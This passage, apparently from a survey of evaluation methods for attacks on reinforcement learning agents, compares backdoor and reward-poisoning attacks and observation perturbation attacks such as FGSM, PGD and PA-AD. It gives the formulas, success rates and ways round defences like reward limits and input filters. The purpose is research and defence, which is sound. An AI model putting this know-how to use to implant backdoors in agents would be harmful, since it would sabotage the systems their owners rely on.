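| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0 |
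| Sumo | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 |

The victim won less often in every game when it saw the trigger, but in Run to Goal (Humans) it also lost less often, because more than two thirds of the games ended in a tie. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the loss rate by 4 to 33 points, which is true only of the other three games. If a tie counts as half a win, the victim's score in Run to Goal (Humans) fell only from 47.45 to 44.55 per 100 games. In that game, the backdoor would satisfy an attacker who only needs to stop the victim from winning, but not one who wants to win.

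Wang and colleagues compared the untriggered victim with normal agents, and the win rates were similar except in Sumo, where the victim won 28.1% and a normal agent 35.5%. They didn't report how often a normal agent beats an opponent that pauses. A pause should make the opponent easier to beat, so adding this control might make the backdoor look stronger.

### Poisoning that only lowers the return

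Some attackers use no trigger because they only want training to fail. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who can change only rewards and knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. ASR does not apply to this kind of attack, whose goal is a low return without any trigger.

Their two main attacks start from a randomly generated policy π†, which assigns an action to every situation. With a short list of actions, the rules are:

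- *Action evasion:* subtract a fixed penalty whenever the agent takes the action π† assigns.
- *Action inducing:* subtract the penalty whenever it takes any other action.

Action evasion makes the agent avoid one arbitrary action in each situation. In a maze, this will probably block the only correct turn at some crossroads. In an open field, the agent only has to take a detour, so the attacker does better with action inducing, which teaches the agent to follow a random policy. With continuous actions, both rules depend on how close the agent's action is to the one π† assigns.

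Neither attack has to change many rewards, because the attacker rarely needs to act once the agent has learned to avoid the penalised actions. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. After the first few rounds of training, the agents seldom took those actions.

The agent was tested under the true rewards after each round of training, and the measure of the attack's success was the agent's highest score, averaged over ten runs. This is a demanding test because the attacker has to spoil every version of the agent. It probably understates the damage, since an owner who sees only corrupted rewards may not know which version is best.

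The two attacks were limited in how much they could change a single reward, how much they could change rewards in total over an episode, and what share of training steps they could affect, which ranged from 0.5% to 20%. Across eight control tasks and six learning algorithms, at least one of the attacks usually lowered the best score substantially. Exceptions included a variant of DQN on LunarLander, a landing task. Which attack did more damage depended on the task and the algorithm.

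They also compared their attacks with one that changes rewards at random times, which is a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues prove that it is ineffective when every policy produces episodes of the same length, because all policies then lose the same amount of reward. The comparison with unpoisoned training is more informative.

### Fixed and adaptive rewards in backdoor attacks

At every triggered step, TrojDRL gives the same reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other action. The penalty matters because the algorithm Kiourti and colleagues attacked learns from how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. If every action received +1, the target action would be no better than average.

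Later versions replace ±1 with ±c, where the attacker chooses c. A larger c can outweigh a larger loss of future reward, but it can also distort normal play, because the agent may change its behaviour elsewhere to collect more of these bonuses. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small environments to prove that no fixed c can achieve both the attacker's aims in every task.

SleeperNets instead adapts the reward to each situation by cancelling a share α of the future return. In the theory behind the attack, it also changes the reward r just before the trigger:

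r′ = r − γ·V(f(s′)) + γ·V(s′)

Here s′ is the next state and V is its value to the agent. The formula replaces the value of the triggered state with the value it would have had without the trigger, so the agent's earlier choices are valued exactly as they would be in normal training.

The researchers prove that, with exact values, the best policy in the altered training always follows the trigger and is also the best policy in the original task. The drawback is that the altered rewards are unbounded. If the agent expects a future return of 50, the attacker has to subtract about 50 from a single reward.

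### SleeperNets against TrojDRL and BadRL

Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO agents in six tasks. They used the version of TrojDRL that cannot change the agent's actions, and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Each cell of the table gives the ASR followed by the benign return ratio, both as percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Poisoning rate β | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL, hand-made trigger |
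|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |

Only SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) in every task. The three attacks had nearly the same ASR in Breakout, so testing only on that game would not have shown the differences between them.

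Attack success rate and benign return have to be read together. BadRL kept the full benign return in Highway Merge, but only because it implanted almost no backdoor. TrojDRL reached a 73.0% attack success rate in Car Racing, but its agent earned only about a quarter of the normal return, which an owner would be unlikely to accept.

The table shows results for the better of two values of c, but choosing the better one requires deciding whether ASR or benign return matters more. In Car Racing, TrojDRL's lower c gave an ASR of 18.1% and a benign return ratio of 96.2%. The table reports the higher c, which improved the ASR but severely reduced the benign return. Readers need the results for both values to see that neither achieved a high ASR while preserving the benign return.

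The researchers also tried more settings for SleeperNets, with three values of α as well as two of c. Using α = 1 and the higher c throughout would have given nearly the same results, at least 99.3% in all six tasks, so the extra tuning doesn't explain its lead.

The comparison is weaker evidence about BadRL as published, because Rathbun and colleagues left out its optimised trigger. Optimising the trigger requires access to the agent's network, which their attacker didn't have. Trigger design can matter a great deal. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when the trigger appears, which inputs it changes and what values it gives them. Its best success rates against PPO agents were 99.94% in Acrobot, 98.33% in Hopper, 97.96% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged walking robot) and 97.11% in Pendulum.

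BadRL's focus on situations where the target action hurts the agent's return also made the attack less effective. The target action is hardest to teach in these situations, and Highway Merge has few of them. BadRL therefore used much less than its 0.5% poisoning budget, so attacks with the same budget did not poison the same amount of data.

Varying the budget gives a fairer picture than any single rate. In Highway Merge with c = 40, SleeperNets' ASR rose from 1.1% at β = 0.1% to 95.1% at β = 0.25%. TrojDRL reached 57.2% at β = 0.5% and 92.1% at β = 2.5%, where its benign return ratio was 89.1%. The paper's table of budgets appears to swap the rows for TrojDRL and BadRL, since the text and another table both give 57.2% as TrojDRL's ASR.

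### What happens when rewards must stay within the natural range

A reward change of 40 is very large in Highway Merge, where agents earned about 15 over an entire episode in the same research group's later experiments. An owner who scanned the rewards would notice it.

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues therefore limited each attack's rewards to the range already observed in normal training. SleeperNets' success rate fell sharply in both Q\*bert and Highway Merge, but the limit wasn't the only difference from the earlier paper.

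| Setting for SleeperNets | Q\*bert, 2024 | Q\*bert, 2025 | Highway Merge, 2024 | Highway Merge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards | No limit | Natural range | No limit | Natural range |
| β | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 10% |
| c and α | Best of several | c = 1, α = 1 | Best of several | c = 1, α = 1 |
| Seeds | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| ASR | 100% | 55.6% | 100% | 1.5% |

The larger β can't easily explain the fall, since it was 10 times the earlier rate in Q\*bert and 20 times in Highway Merge. The fixed settings can't explain it in Q\*bert either, because c = 1 and α = 1 had already given 100% in the 2024 experiments. In Highway Merge, c = 1 might have failed even without the limit, since c = 5 and α = 1 had reached only 33.5% without one.

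These settings also work poorly under the limit. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the discounted future return is 5. SleeperNets would assign 1 − 5 = −4 to the target action and −1 − 5 = −6 to any other. Both become 0 when moved to the nearest permitted value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An attacker who knew about the limit would do better to assign 1 to the target action and 0 to all others.

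TrojDRL in effect did that in the same experiments, because the researchers set its c to 100 and the limit cut this down to the highest and lowest permitted rewards. It also forced the agent to take the target action on some poisoned steps, which the 2024 version did not. Even so, its ASR was 22.5% in Q\*bert and 1.2% in Highway Merge, compared with 98.4% and 57.2% in 2024. The failures are therefore not just due to poor settings for SleeperNets.

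The best evidence comes from a direct comparison on Q\*bert at β = 0.3%. Without a limit, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6, although normal rewards ranged from 0 to 1. When Rathbun and colleagues enforced the normal range, the success of both attacks dropped significantly. The game and the poisoning rate were the same, so the limit is the most likely cause of the drop.

Limiting poisoned rewards to their natural range doesn't make agents safe. Under this limit, Q-Incept, which also rewrites the stored actions, reached a 100% attack success rate in Q\*bert. It reached 98.3% at a poisoning rate of β = 0.03%, the rate SleeperNets used without a limit. In Highway Merge, it averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across seeds. The limit made almost no difference in Breakout, where SleeperNets still reached 100% and TrojDRL 99.3% at β = 0.1%.

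Evaluators also have to define "natural". Kiourti and colleagues described TrojDRL's rewards as within the normal range because they assumed rewards between −1 and 1. By the 2025 definition, a reward of −1 is out of range in Q\*bert, where the agent never receives less than 0. It also matters whether the attacker changes rewards before or after the training program clips them, because clipping can erase only the earlier changes.

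### Faults to look for

Many evaluations test a trigger only in the form the agent saw during training, such as the same patch in the same corner. This measures how well the agent memorised the patch, and a small change to the patch might break the attack. In Rathbun and colleagues' Q\*bert experiments, a filter that removes unusual patterns from the screen distorted the trigger and reduced Q-Incept's ASR to 18%, while the agent's return stayed high. An attacker who knew about the filter could still get around it, because when Rathbun and colleagues trained the agent on the distorted trigger instead, no filter setting stopped the attack without ruining the agent's play.

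A trigger's position can also affect whether a network learns the backdoor. Karra and colleagues trained image classifiers to misread handwritten digits that carried a small symbol. With half of the training images of the chosen digit poisoned, 14 or 15 networks in each group of 15 learned the backdoor and kept their normal accuracy when the unrotated symbol stayed in one place. Only 2 of 15 did when its position varied. Although these networks were classifiers rather than agents, the result is a good reason to test a trigger in several positions. On a robot, the evaluator should also leave the other sensors unaltered, as in the TurtleBot3 trials of *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*.

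Another mistake is to confuse the initial poisoning rate with the final one. In the SleeperNets experiments, the attackers stopped poisoning whenever the current ASR was 100%. Rathbun and colleagues report rates as low as 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading, but the budgets were 0.03% and 0.005%. The low figures don't show that an attacker could have started at those rates and succeeded. This method also requires the additional ability to track the ASR during training. A report should therefore give any stopping rule, along with the budget and the number of altered steps.

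The most basic omission is the base rate, meaning how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues made this comparison, but the Q-Incept paper gives no such figure. In Q\*bert, the target action was to move right, which an agent choosing at random among the six possible actions would do 16.7% of the time. TrojDRL's ASR there was 15.4% at β = 0.1%, which may not reflect any backdoor. In Safety Car, the target action was to accelerate, and TrojDRL's ASR was 54.0% at β = 0.1%. A car on its way to a goal accelerates often, so much of that figure could be ordinary driving. Testing unpoisoned agents on the same triggered observations would show how much, and requires no extra training because the evaluator already needs those agents to judge the benign return.

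## Measuring an attack on what the agent observes

The usual measure of an observation attack is the return the victim still earns under it. A high return can mean either that the agent is robust or that the attack was poor, and much of the work in a good evaluation goes into determining which.

### The procedure

1. Choose a norm and several values of ε, including zero.
2. Decide whether the attacker may act at every step or only at a fixed share of them.
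3. At each permitted step, compute a changed observation x′ within ε of the true observation x and give the agent x′. The game itself continues from its true state.
4. Record the undiscounted return over many episodes at each ε.
5. Repeat the test with random noise of the same size, to see how much damage needs no skill.
6. Plot return against ε for the attack and for the noise.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the inputs. Evaluators usually rescale Atari pixels to between 0 and 1, so one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Huang and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 under the ℓ∞ norm, about a quarter of one grey level, often cut an agent's return by half or more.

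They also tested the ℓ₁ norm, which limits the sum of all changes. They set the limit to ε·d, where d is the number of inputs, to make the budgets comparable. Four pictures of 84 × 84 pixels contain 28,224 inputs, so ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white. The ℓ₁ attacker did the most damage at the same ε, but a person could see its changes. Curves for different norms belong on one plot only if the evaluator explains how the budgets correspond.

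### Gradient attacks in one step or several

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers. Let a\* be the action the agent prefers when it sees x, and define the loss

J(x) = −log π(a\* | x)

The loss rises as a\* becomes less probable. Its gradient ∇J(x) gives the rate of increase for a small change in each input, and FGSM changes every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

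x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

If the loss were a linear function of the inputs, this would be the best possible attack under the ℓ∞ norm, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. With 28,224 inputs, individually invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

A toy policy sees only the ball's horizontal position b and the paddle's position p, and moves right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−20(b − p))). When b = 0.52 and p = 0.48, the ball is slightly to the right of the paddle, and the agent moves right with probability 0.69. The gradient of the loss is −6.2 for b and +6.2 for p, so FGSM with ε = 0.03 lowers b to 0.49 and raises p to 0.51. The probability of moving right falls to 0.40, so an agent that takes the more probable action now moves left, away from the ball.

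Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. With δ for the total change so far,

δ_{k+1} = clip(δ_k + α · sign(∇J(x + δ_k)), −ε, ε)

The clipping keeps every input within its budget. FGSM is PGD with a single step and α = ε. On the toy policy, three PGD steps of 0.01 end at the same point as FGSM because the gradient's signs never change. In a deep network, the signs can change between steps, so PGD usually finds a stronger attack.

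Gradient-based attacks need an adjustment for DQN agents, because a tiny change to a pixel normally leaves the highest-valued action the same, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues solved this by turning the action values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher values higher probabilities, and using these only to compute the attack. Without this step, the attack does nothing, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agent is robust.

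Attacks computed on a substitute network lowered the return less than attacks computed on the victim, and less still when the substitute had been trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. But in most games, attacks computed on a substitute still lowered the return considerably.

### Attacking only some of the steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that an attacker who alters every frame is easy to detect and wastes most of the effort. They limited the number of attacked steps as well as the size of each change. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action:

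attack at s if max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s) ≥ h

The threshold h controls how often the attacker acts. In the Pong example, it limits attacks to moments when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and one wrong move would lose the point.

At each chosen step, the attacker tried to make the agent take its least preferred action while changing no pixel by more than 0.007. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

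The share of attacked steps is therefore a second budget, separate from ε. An evaluator can show its effect by fixing ε and plotting return against that share. As a control, the evaluator can attack the same share of steps at random moments to measure how much the timing contributes.

Lin and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and 25% was the lowest share of time steps at which their attack matched one on every step. An attacker who could not test thresholds beforehand might need to attack more often. The rule Lin and colleagues use also measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much reward it would lose by taking another. A policy can be nearly certain of one action when another would do just as well.

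Lin and colleagues also built an attack that steers the agent towards a chosen state. A video-prediction model forecasts the result of many possible action sequences, and the attacker picks the one that ends closest to a picture of the target state. The attacker then perturbs the observation to make the agent take the first action in that sequence, and plans again. They counted an attack as successful if the final picture was close enough to the target, since return would be the wrong measure here. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts less accurate.

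### Attackers that learn

A test of robustness is supposed to find the lowest return that any permitted attacker could cause. Every attack gives only an upper bound on it:

worst-case return ≤ return under any attack tested

A weak attack leaves this bound far too high, and the agent looks robust.

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, make the preferred action less likely at the current step and ignore what happens later. This makes them weak, because the agent may take its second-best action, which is often nearly as good. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, point out that a stronger attacker would plan ahead and lead the agent into a trap. They compared attacks with the following objectives.

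| Attack | What it optimises at each step | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MinBest | Lowest probability of the agent's preferred action | The victim's weights |
| MinQ | Action with the lowest value according to the victim's own value network | Weights, including a value network |
| MaxDiff | Largest difference between the action probabilities with and without the change | Weights |
| Robust Sarsa | Action with the lowest value according to a value network the attacker trains | Weights and episodes of the victim's play |
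| SA-RL | Lowest total return, using a learned policy that outputs the changed observation | The victim's observations and rewards |
| PA-AD | Lowest total return, using a learned policy that outputs how to shift the victim's choice | Weights, observations and rewards |

Huang and colleagues used the MinBest objective. Robust Sarsa extends the MinQ idea to agents such as PPO, which have no action-value network. Its value estimates include later rewards, but only for a victim that plays normally after the current step, so an attacker can't use them to plan a series of deceptions.

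SA-RL treats the victim as part of the environment and trains a second agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. If trained perfectly, this attacker would be the strongest possible. It is difficult to train on Atari games, though, because it has to learn to output 28,224 numbers at every step.

PA-AD splits the attack between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a trained agent that chooses which way to push the victim's action probabilities, or which action to force if the victim always takes its top-rated action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this is a much smaller problem than choosing pixel changes directly. The actor, which needs no training, then uses gradients to find a change to the observation, within ε, that pushes the victim as far as possible in the chosen direction. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director with a perfect actor gives an optimal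 attack, though in practice both are approximate.

The experiments covered 13 combinations of game and victim, and the table gives average returns for eight of them. All attacks used the ℓ∞ norm, and attacks in the same row used the same ε. A2C, a relative of PPO, has no value network that MinQ can use.

| Victim and game | ε | No attack | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
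|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 353 | 44 |
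| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |

PA-AD produced the lowest average in all 13 combinations, although its lead over MinBest with momentum was negligible in two of them, DQN on Seaquest and A2C on Pong. The DQN Pong agent still wins comfortably under MaxDiff but loses every point under PA-AD with the same budget, so an evaluator who used only MaxDiff would overestimate its robustness. The ranking of the weaker attacks also varies across combinations. MaxDiff nearly ruins the A2C agent's performance in Seaquest but barely affects the one in Breakout, so no single low-compute attack is a safe choice.

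SA-RL had almost no effect in these games. Its objective is as good as PA-AD's, but it didn't learn a useful attack in the same number of training steps. It worked well on MuJoCo tasks, where observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers. It lowered a Half Cheetah agent's return from 7,117 to −660, while PA-AD lowered it to −356. In Ant, which has the largest observations, PA-AD did far more damage, lowering the return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL.

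Learned attackers also exposed weaknesses in agents trained to be robust. One such agent, ATLA-PPO in Ant, had a return of 3,765 under SA-RL, the kind of attacker used in its training, but only 220 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then trained their own agents against PA-AD. Their Hopper agent had the opposite weakness, with a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Testing an agent only with the attack it trained against will tend to overstate its robustness.

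### When gradients mislead

Gradient attacks can also fail when the network's output is flat around an observation, because the gradient is then close to zero even if a slightly larger change to the observation would alter the action. Some methods for training robust agents produce such networks by accident.

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, met this problem while training DQN agents against gradually larger perturbations. One of their Pong agents had gradients near zero almost everywhere. They therefore tested their DQN agents with four attacks and reported the lowest return:

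- PGD with 30 steps;
- FGSM from one random starting point within the budget;
- FGSM from up to 1,000 random starting points, stopping at the first result that changes the action;
- FGSM from 1,000 random starting points, keeping the result that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

Random starting points help because some of them lie outside the flat region. When gradients were misleading, the random search was the strongest attack in many cases; otherwise, PGD usually was. If the random search does much better than the gradient attacks, this suggests that the gradient attacks have failed. An attack transferred from another network provides a further check because it doesn't use the victim's gradients.

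The choice of attack can overturn a published result. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues introduced the RADIAL training method and tested it with 10-step PGD. At ε = 5/255, their DQN agents scored 21 in Pong, 1,182.5 in BankHeist and 23,820 in RoadRunner. Wu and Vorobeychik ran stronger tests on RADIAL agents at the same ε and measured −17.7, 581.5 and 7,195. Both papers report the same unattacked return in BankHeist, so the networks were probably the same.

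The plot of return against ε can also reveal a failed attack. Every change permitted at ε = 10/255 is also permitted at 20/255, so the worst-case return cannot rise with ε. One of the Freeway agents in Wu and Vorobeychik's comparison scored 9.7 at 10/255, 11.6 at 15/255 and 18.0 at 20/255, so the attacks at the larger budgets must have missed more damaging changes that were available to them. A simple correction is to report, for each ε, the lowest return found at that ε or any smaller one.

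A rising curve may, however, have a simpler explanation than misleading gradients. Oikarinen and colleagues also saw PGD raise some agents' returns, which they explain by noting that standard PGD is optimized only to change the agent's action, and the new action is sometimes better. PA-AD avoids this fault because it optimizes directly for low return, but its actor still needs usable gradients.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

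Another approach avoids searching for perturbations. Given an observation and an ε, a technique called interval bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and returns a lower and an upper bound on the output for each action. No perturbation within ε can push an output outside its bounds. An attacker might be able to force action i only if

upper bound of i ≥ the highest lower bound of any action

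Suppose a DQN agent estimates the following values in Breakout.

| Action | Estimated value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Could an attacker force it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | Possibly |
| Do nothing | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Possibly |
| Move right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | No |

The highest lower bound is 3.2, and the value of "move right" can't reach it, so the attack can't make the agent choose that action. The *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* of Oikarinen and colleagues makes the agent take the possible action with the lowest estimated value, which here is "do nothing". It repeats this at every step and adds up the rewards. Running one episode this way takes little more computation than ordinary play.

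The measure approximates a stricter one, the *Absolute Worst-Case Reward*, which tries every sequence of possible actions and keeps the lowest total. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, then

Absolute Worst-Case Reward ≤ true worst-case return ≤ return under any attack tested

The time needed to try every sequence grows exponentially with episode length, so the absolute version is practical only for very short episodes. The greedy version may be too pessimistic, because the bounds are often loose enough to include actions that no real perturbation could cause. It may also be too optimistic, because the action that looks worst now doesn't always lead to the worst outcome, and the agent's value estimates may be wrong.

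Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two versions on a small task in Freeway, where the agent had to earn its first reward within 80 frames. The versions agreed in every episode at three values of ε. At two other values, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy version was too optimistic in the remaining three. These results are encouraging, but 80 frames is a tiny part of a game.

The measure is most informative alongside an attack. For a RADIAL agent in RoadRunner at ε = 1/255, the return was 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 by the greedy measure. Both are close to the unattacked return of 44,495, which is good evidence of robustness at that ε. For an ordinary agent trained with A3C in Pong, the return was a perfect 21 under PGD but −21 by the greedy measure. PGD may have missed a much stronger attack, or the bounds may be so loose that they rule out almost nothing. Comparisons by this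 measure favour RADIAL because it trains agents to keep the bounds tight, which ordinary training does not do.

Some papers instead report the *action certification rate*, the share of steps at which the bounds prove that no perturbation can change the action. A rate of 100% means that the attacker could not have altered those episodes. Lower rates are harder to interpret, because they don't show whether the remaining steps matter. Each rate applies only to the ε at which it was computed. In Pong, the SA-DQN agent had a rate of 100% at ε = 1/255 and RADIAL had 89%, but under PGD at 5/255, SA-DQN scored −19.75 and RADIAL scored 21.

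### Training attackers for each victim

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can turn out weak because of a poor learning rate or an unlucky seed. To address this, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained a very large number of attackers in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

Andam and colleagues studied eight ways of training PPO agents with *regularisation*, a term added to the training objective to encourage good or stable behaviour under small changes to the observation. For each method on each of three MuJoCo tasks, they trained 2,328 attackers against the resulting agent (1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa), covering 776 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They report that earlier studies used far fewer attackers, for example 30, 50 or 216.

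They tested each attack over 1,000 episodes and judged each victim by its lowest return across the three kinds of attack. Robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in 13 of the 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three. This doesn't contradict the Atari results, since the tasks and victims were different and many of the gaps between attacks were small. But an evaluator can't assume the attack with the best record will be the strongest against a new agent.

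Using a single attack would also have changed the ranking of the training methods. In Half Cheetah, an agent trained with a method called RaC-Radial earned a return of 4,681 under the Robust Sarsa attack, slightly more than the 4,614 earned by an agent trained with a combination of two older methods. The SA-RL attack reduced the RaC-Radial agent's return to 3,728, while the other agent's worst result was still 4,614. In Walker2d, another agent earned 2,667 under Robust Sarsa but only 1,603 under PA-AD.

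Regularised training did not guarantee robustness either. A Half Cheetah agent trained with the WocaR-RL method had a return of 5,666 without an attack and −89 at worst. Adding a second regularisation term raised the worst return to 4,397 but lowered the return without an attack to 4,786.

Testing one agent in this way took about 1,382 hours of processor time, and the whole comparison took about 33,000. This probably explains why the main results use only one ε per task, since repeating the search at five values would take about 6,900 hours per agent. A smaller laboratory could run the full search at one important ε and use attacks that need less computation for the rest of the curve, as long as it labels which results came from which method.

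The reported returns may still overstate how well the agents withstand attack. Andam and colleagues first discarded agents that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, then ran the full search on the rest and reported the best agent. Because they chose that agent using the same results they published, some of its advantage may be luck. Testing it against attackers trained after the choice would give a fairer figure.

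### Attacks and defences in one library

*RoAd-RL* takes the opposite approach, testing many combinations of agent, attack and defence with attacks that need little compute. It uses three learning algorithms on two families of tasks, LunarLander and Highway, which gives six agents. Each agent is tested under four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence settings, for a total of 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. The defences process the observation before it reaches the agent, for example by averaging recent observations. Every configuration covers five values of ε from 0 to 0.05 and 600 episodes.

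The main measure summarises the whole curve of return against ε:

normalised AUC-ε = area under the curve ÷ area under the curve for the same agent with no attack or defence

A score of 1 means no loss. The library can also compute the average return of the worst episodes and count safety violations, but the published table contains only AUC-ε. Agents that respond very differently to attack can get similar scores. An agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and then declines steadily to zero at 0.05 scores 0.75, while one that loses a quarter of its return by ε = 0.005 and nothing more scores about 0.76.

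Some of the results appear below. SAC is a learning algorithm for continuous actions.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging | Rounding to 4 bits | Clipping outliers | Replacing suspicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
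| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more damage than the attacks. In LunarLander, one defence replaced any observation it flagged as suspicious with an earlier one, which is dangerous when a spacecraft is falling. The DQN agent scored almost the same with this defence, about −2.02, under all three attacks, so the defence itself must have caused most of the loss. Averaging nearly halved the SAC agent's score on Highway, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistently strong. Any test of a defence therefore needs a run with the defence on and no attack.

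The PPO scores show why the victim's skill matters. On LunarLander, the agent was so weak that attacks appeared to improve it, with scores up to 1.47, and the paper warns against reading this as robustness. On Highway, the agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. The most likely explanation is that it takes the same actions whatever it observes, like the agents Machado and colleagues warned about.

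The budgets also differ between algorithms. The library uses the ℓ∞ norm for agents with discrete actions and the ℓ₂ norm (straight-line distance) for agents with continuous actions. A Highway observation has 25 numbers, so at the same ε an ℓ∞ attacker can move it up to five times as far as an ℓ₂ attacker can. Some of the SAC agent's apparent robustness on Highway may come from its smaller budget.

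All three attacks in *RoAd-RL* rely on gradients: FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the few most influential inputs. PGD did less damage than FGSM to the LunarLander DQN agent. The score was 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under FGSM. One possible reason is that the library's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so an input whose gradient changes sign even once can't reach the edge of its budget. Running PGD with larger steps would be an easy way to test this.

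Low scores in the table are sound evidence of weakness, because a real perturbation caused them, but high scores are much weaker evidence of robustness. None of the attacks plans ahead or searches without gradients, and all of them compute their changes on the undefended network, so none is designed to get around the defence. The paper's conclusion that Highway agents are largely robust therefore holds only for these attacks. The library accepts new attacks as plug-ins, and users who want to claim robustness should add at least a random search and an attacker trained against the defended agent.

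## Choosing the games

An attack that takes over an agent playing Breakout may fail against one driving a simulated car, so the choice of games is part of the experimental design. Attack papers usually explain this choice in a sentence or two, if at all.

### Which games attack papers use

The narrowest choice is a single game. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested only Pong, citing lack of space. They compared two ways of timing an FGSM attack. Attacking every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, did little harm, while attacking only when the agent expected a high return did far more damage with about 120 frames. Timing clearly matters in Pong, but testing Pong alone can't show whether it matters as much in a game that awards points steadily.

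*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested its attack on six games. The attacker sees only the agent's inputs and outputs, and searches for a few pixels to change by repeatedly recombining the best candidates found so far. The abstract highlights two results, both from Breakout, and gives no figures for the other five games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in each attacked frame cut every agent's score by more than half, and attacking about six frames out of 535 lowered the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. On most of the six games, changing up to four pixels defeated the agents almost completely.

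The table below covers these two papers and six from earlier sections. Wu and Vorobeychik's paper presents a defence, but its four games are common in work on robustness.

| Paper | Atari games | Other tasks | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders | None | Variety, including games with several enemies |
| Lin and colleagues, 2017 | Chopper Command, Ms. Pacman, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest | None | A balance between games that agents play better and worse than people |
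| Kos and Song, 2017 | Pong | None | Lack of space |
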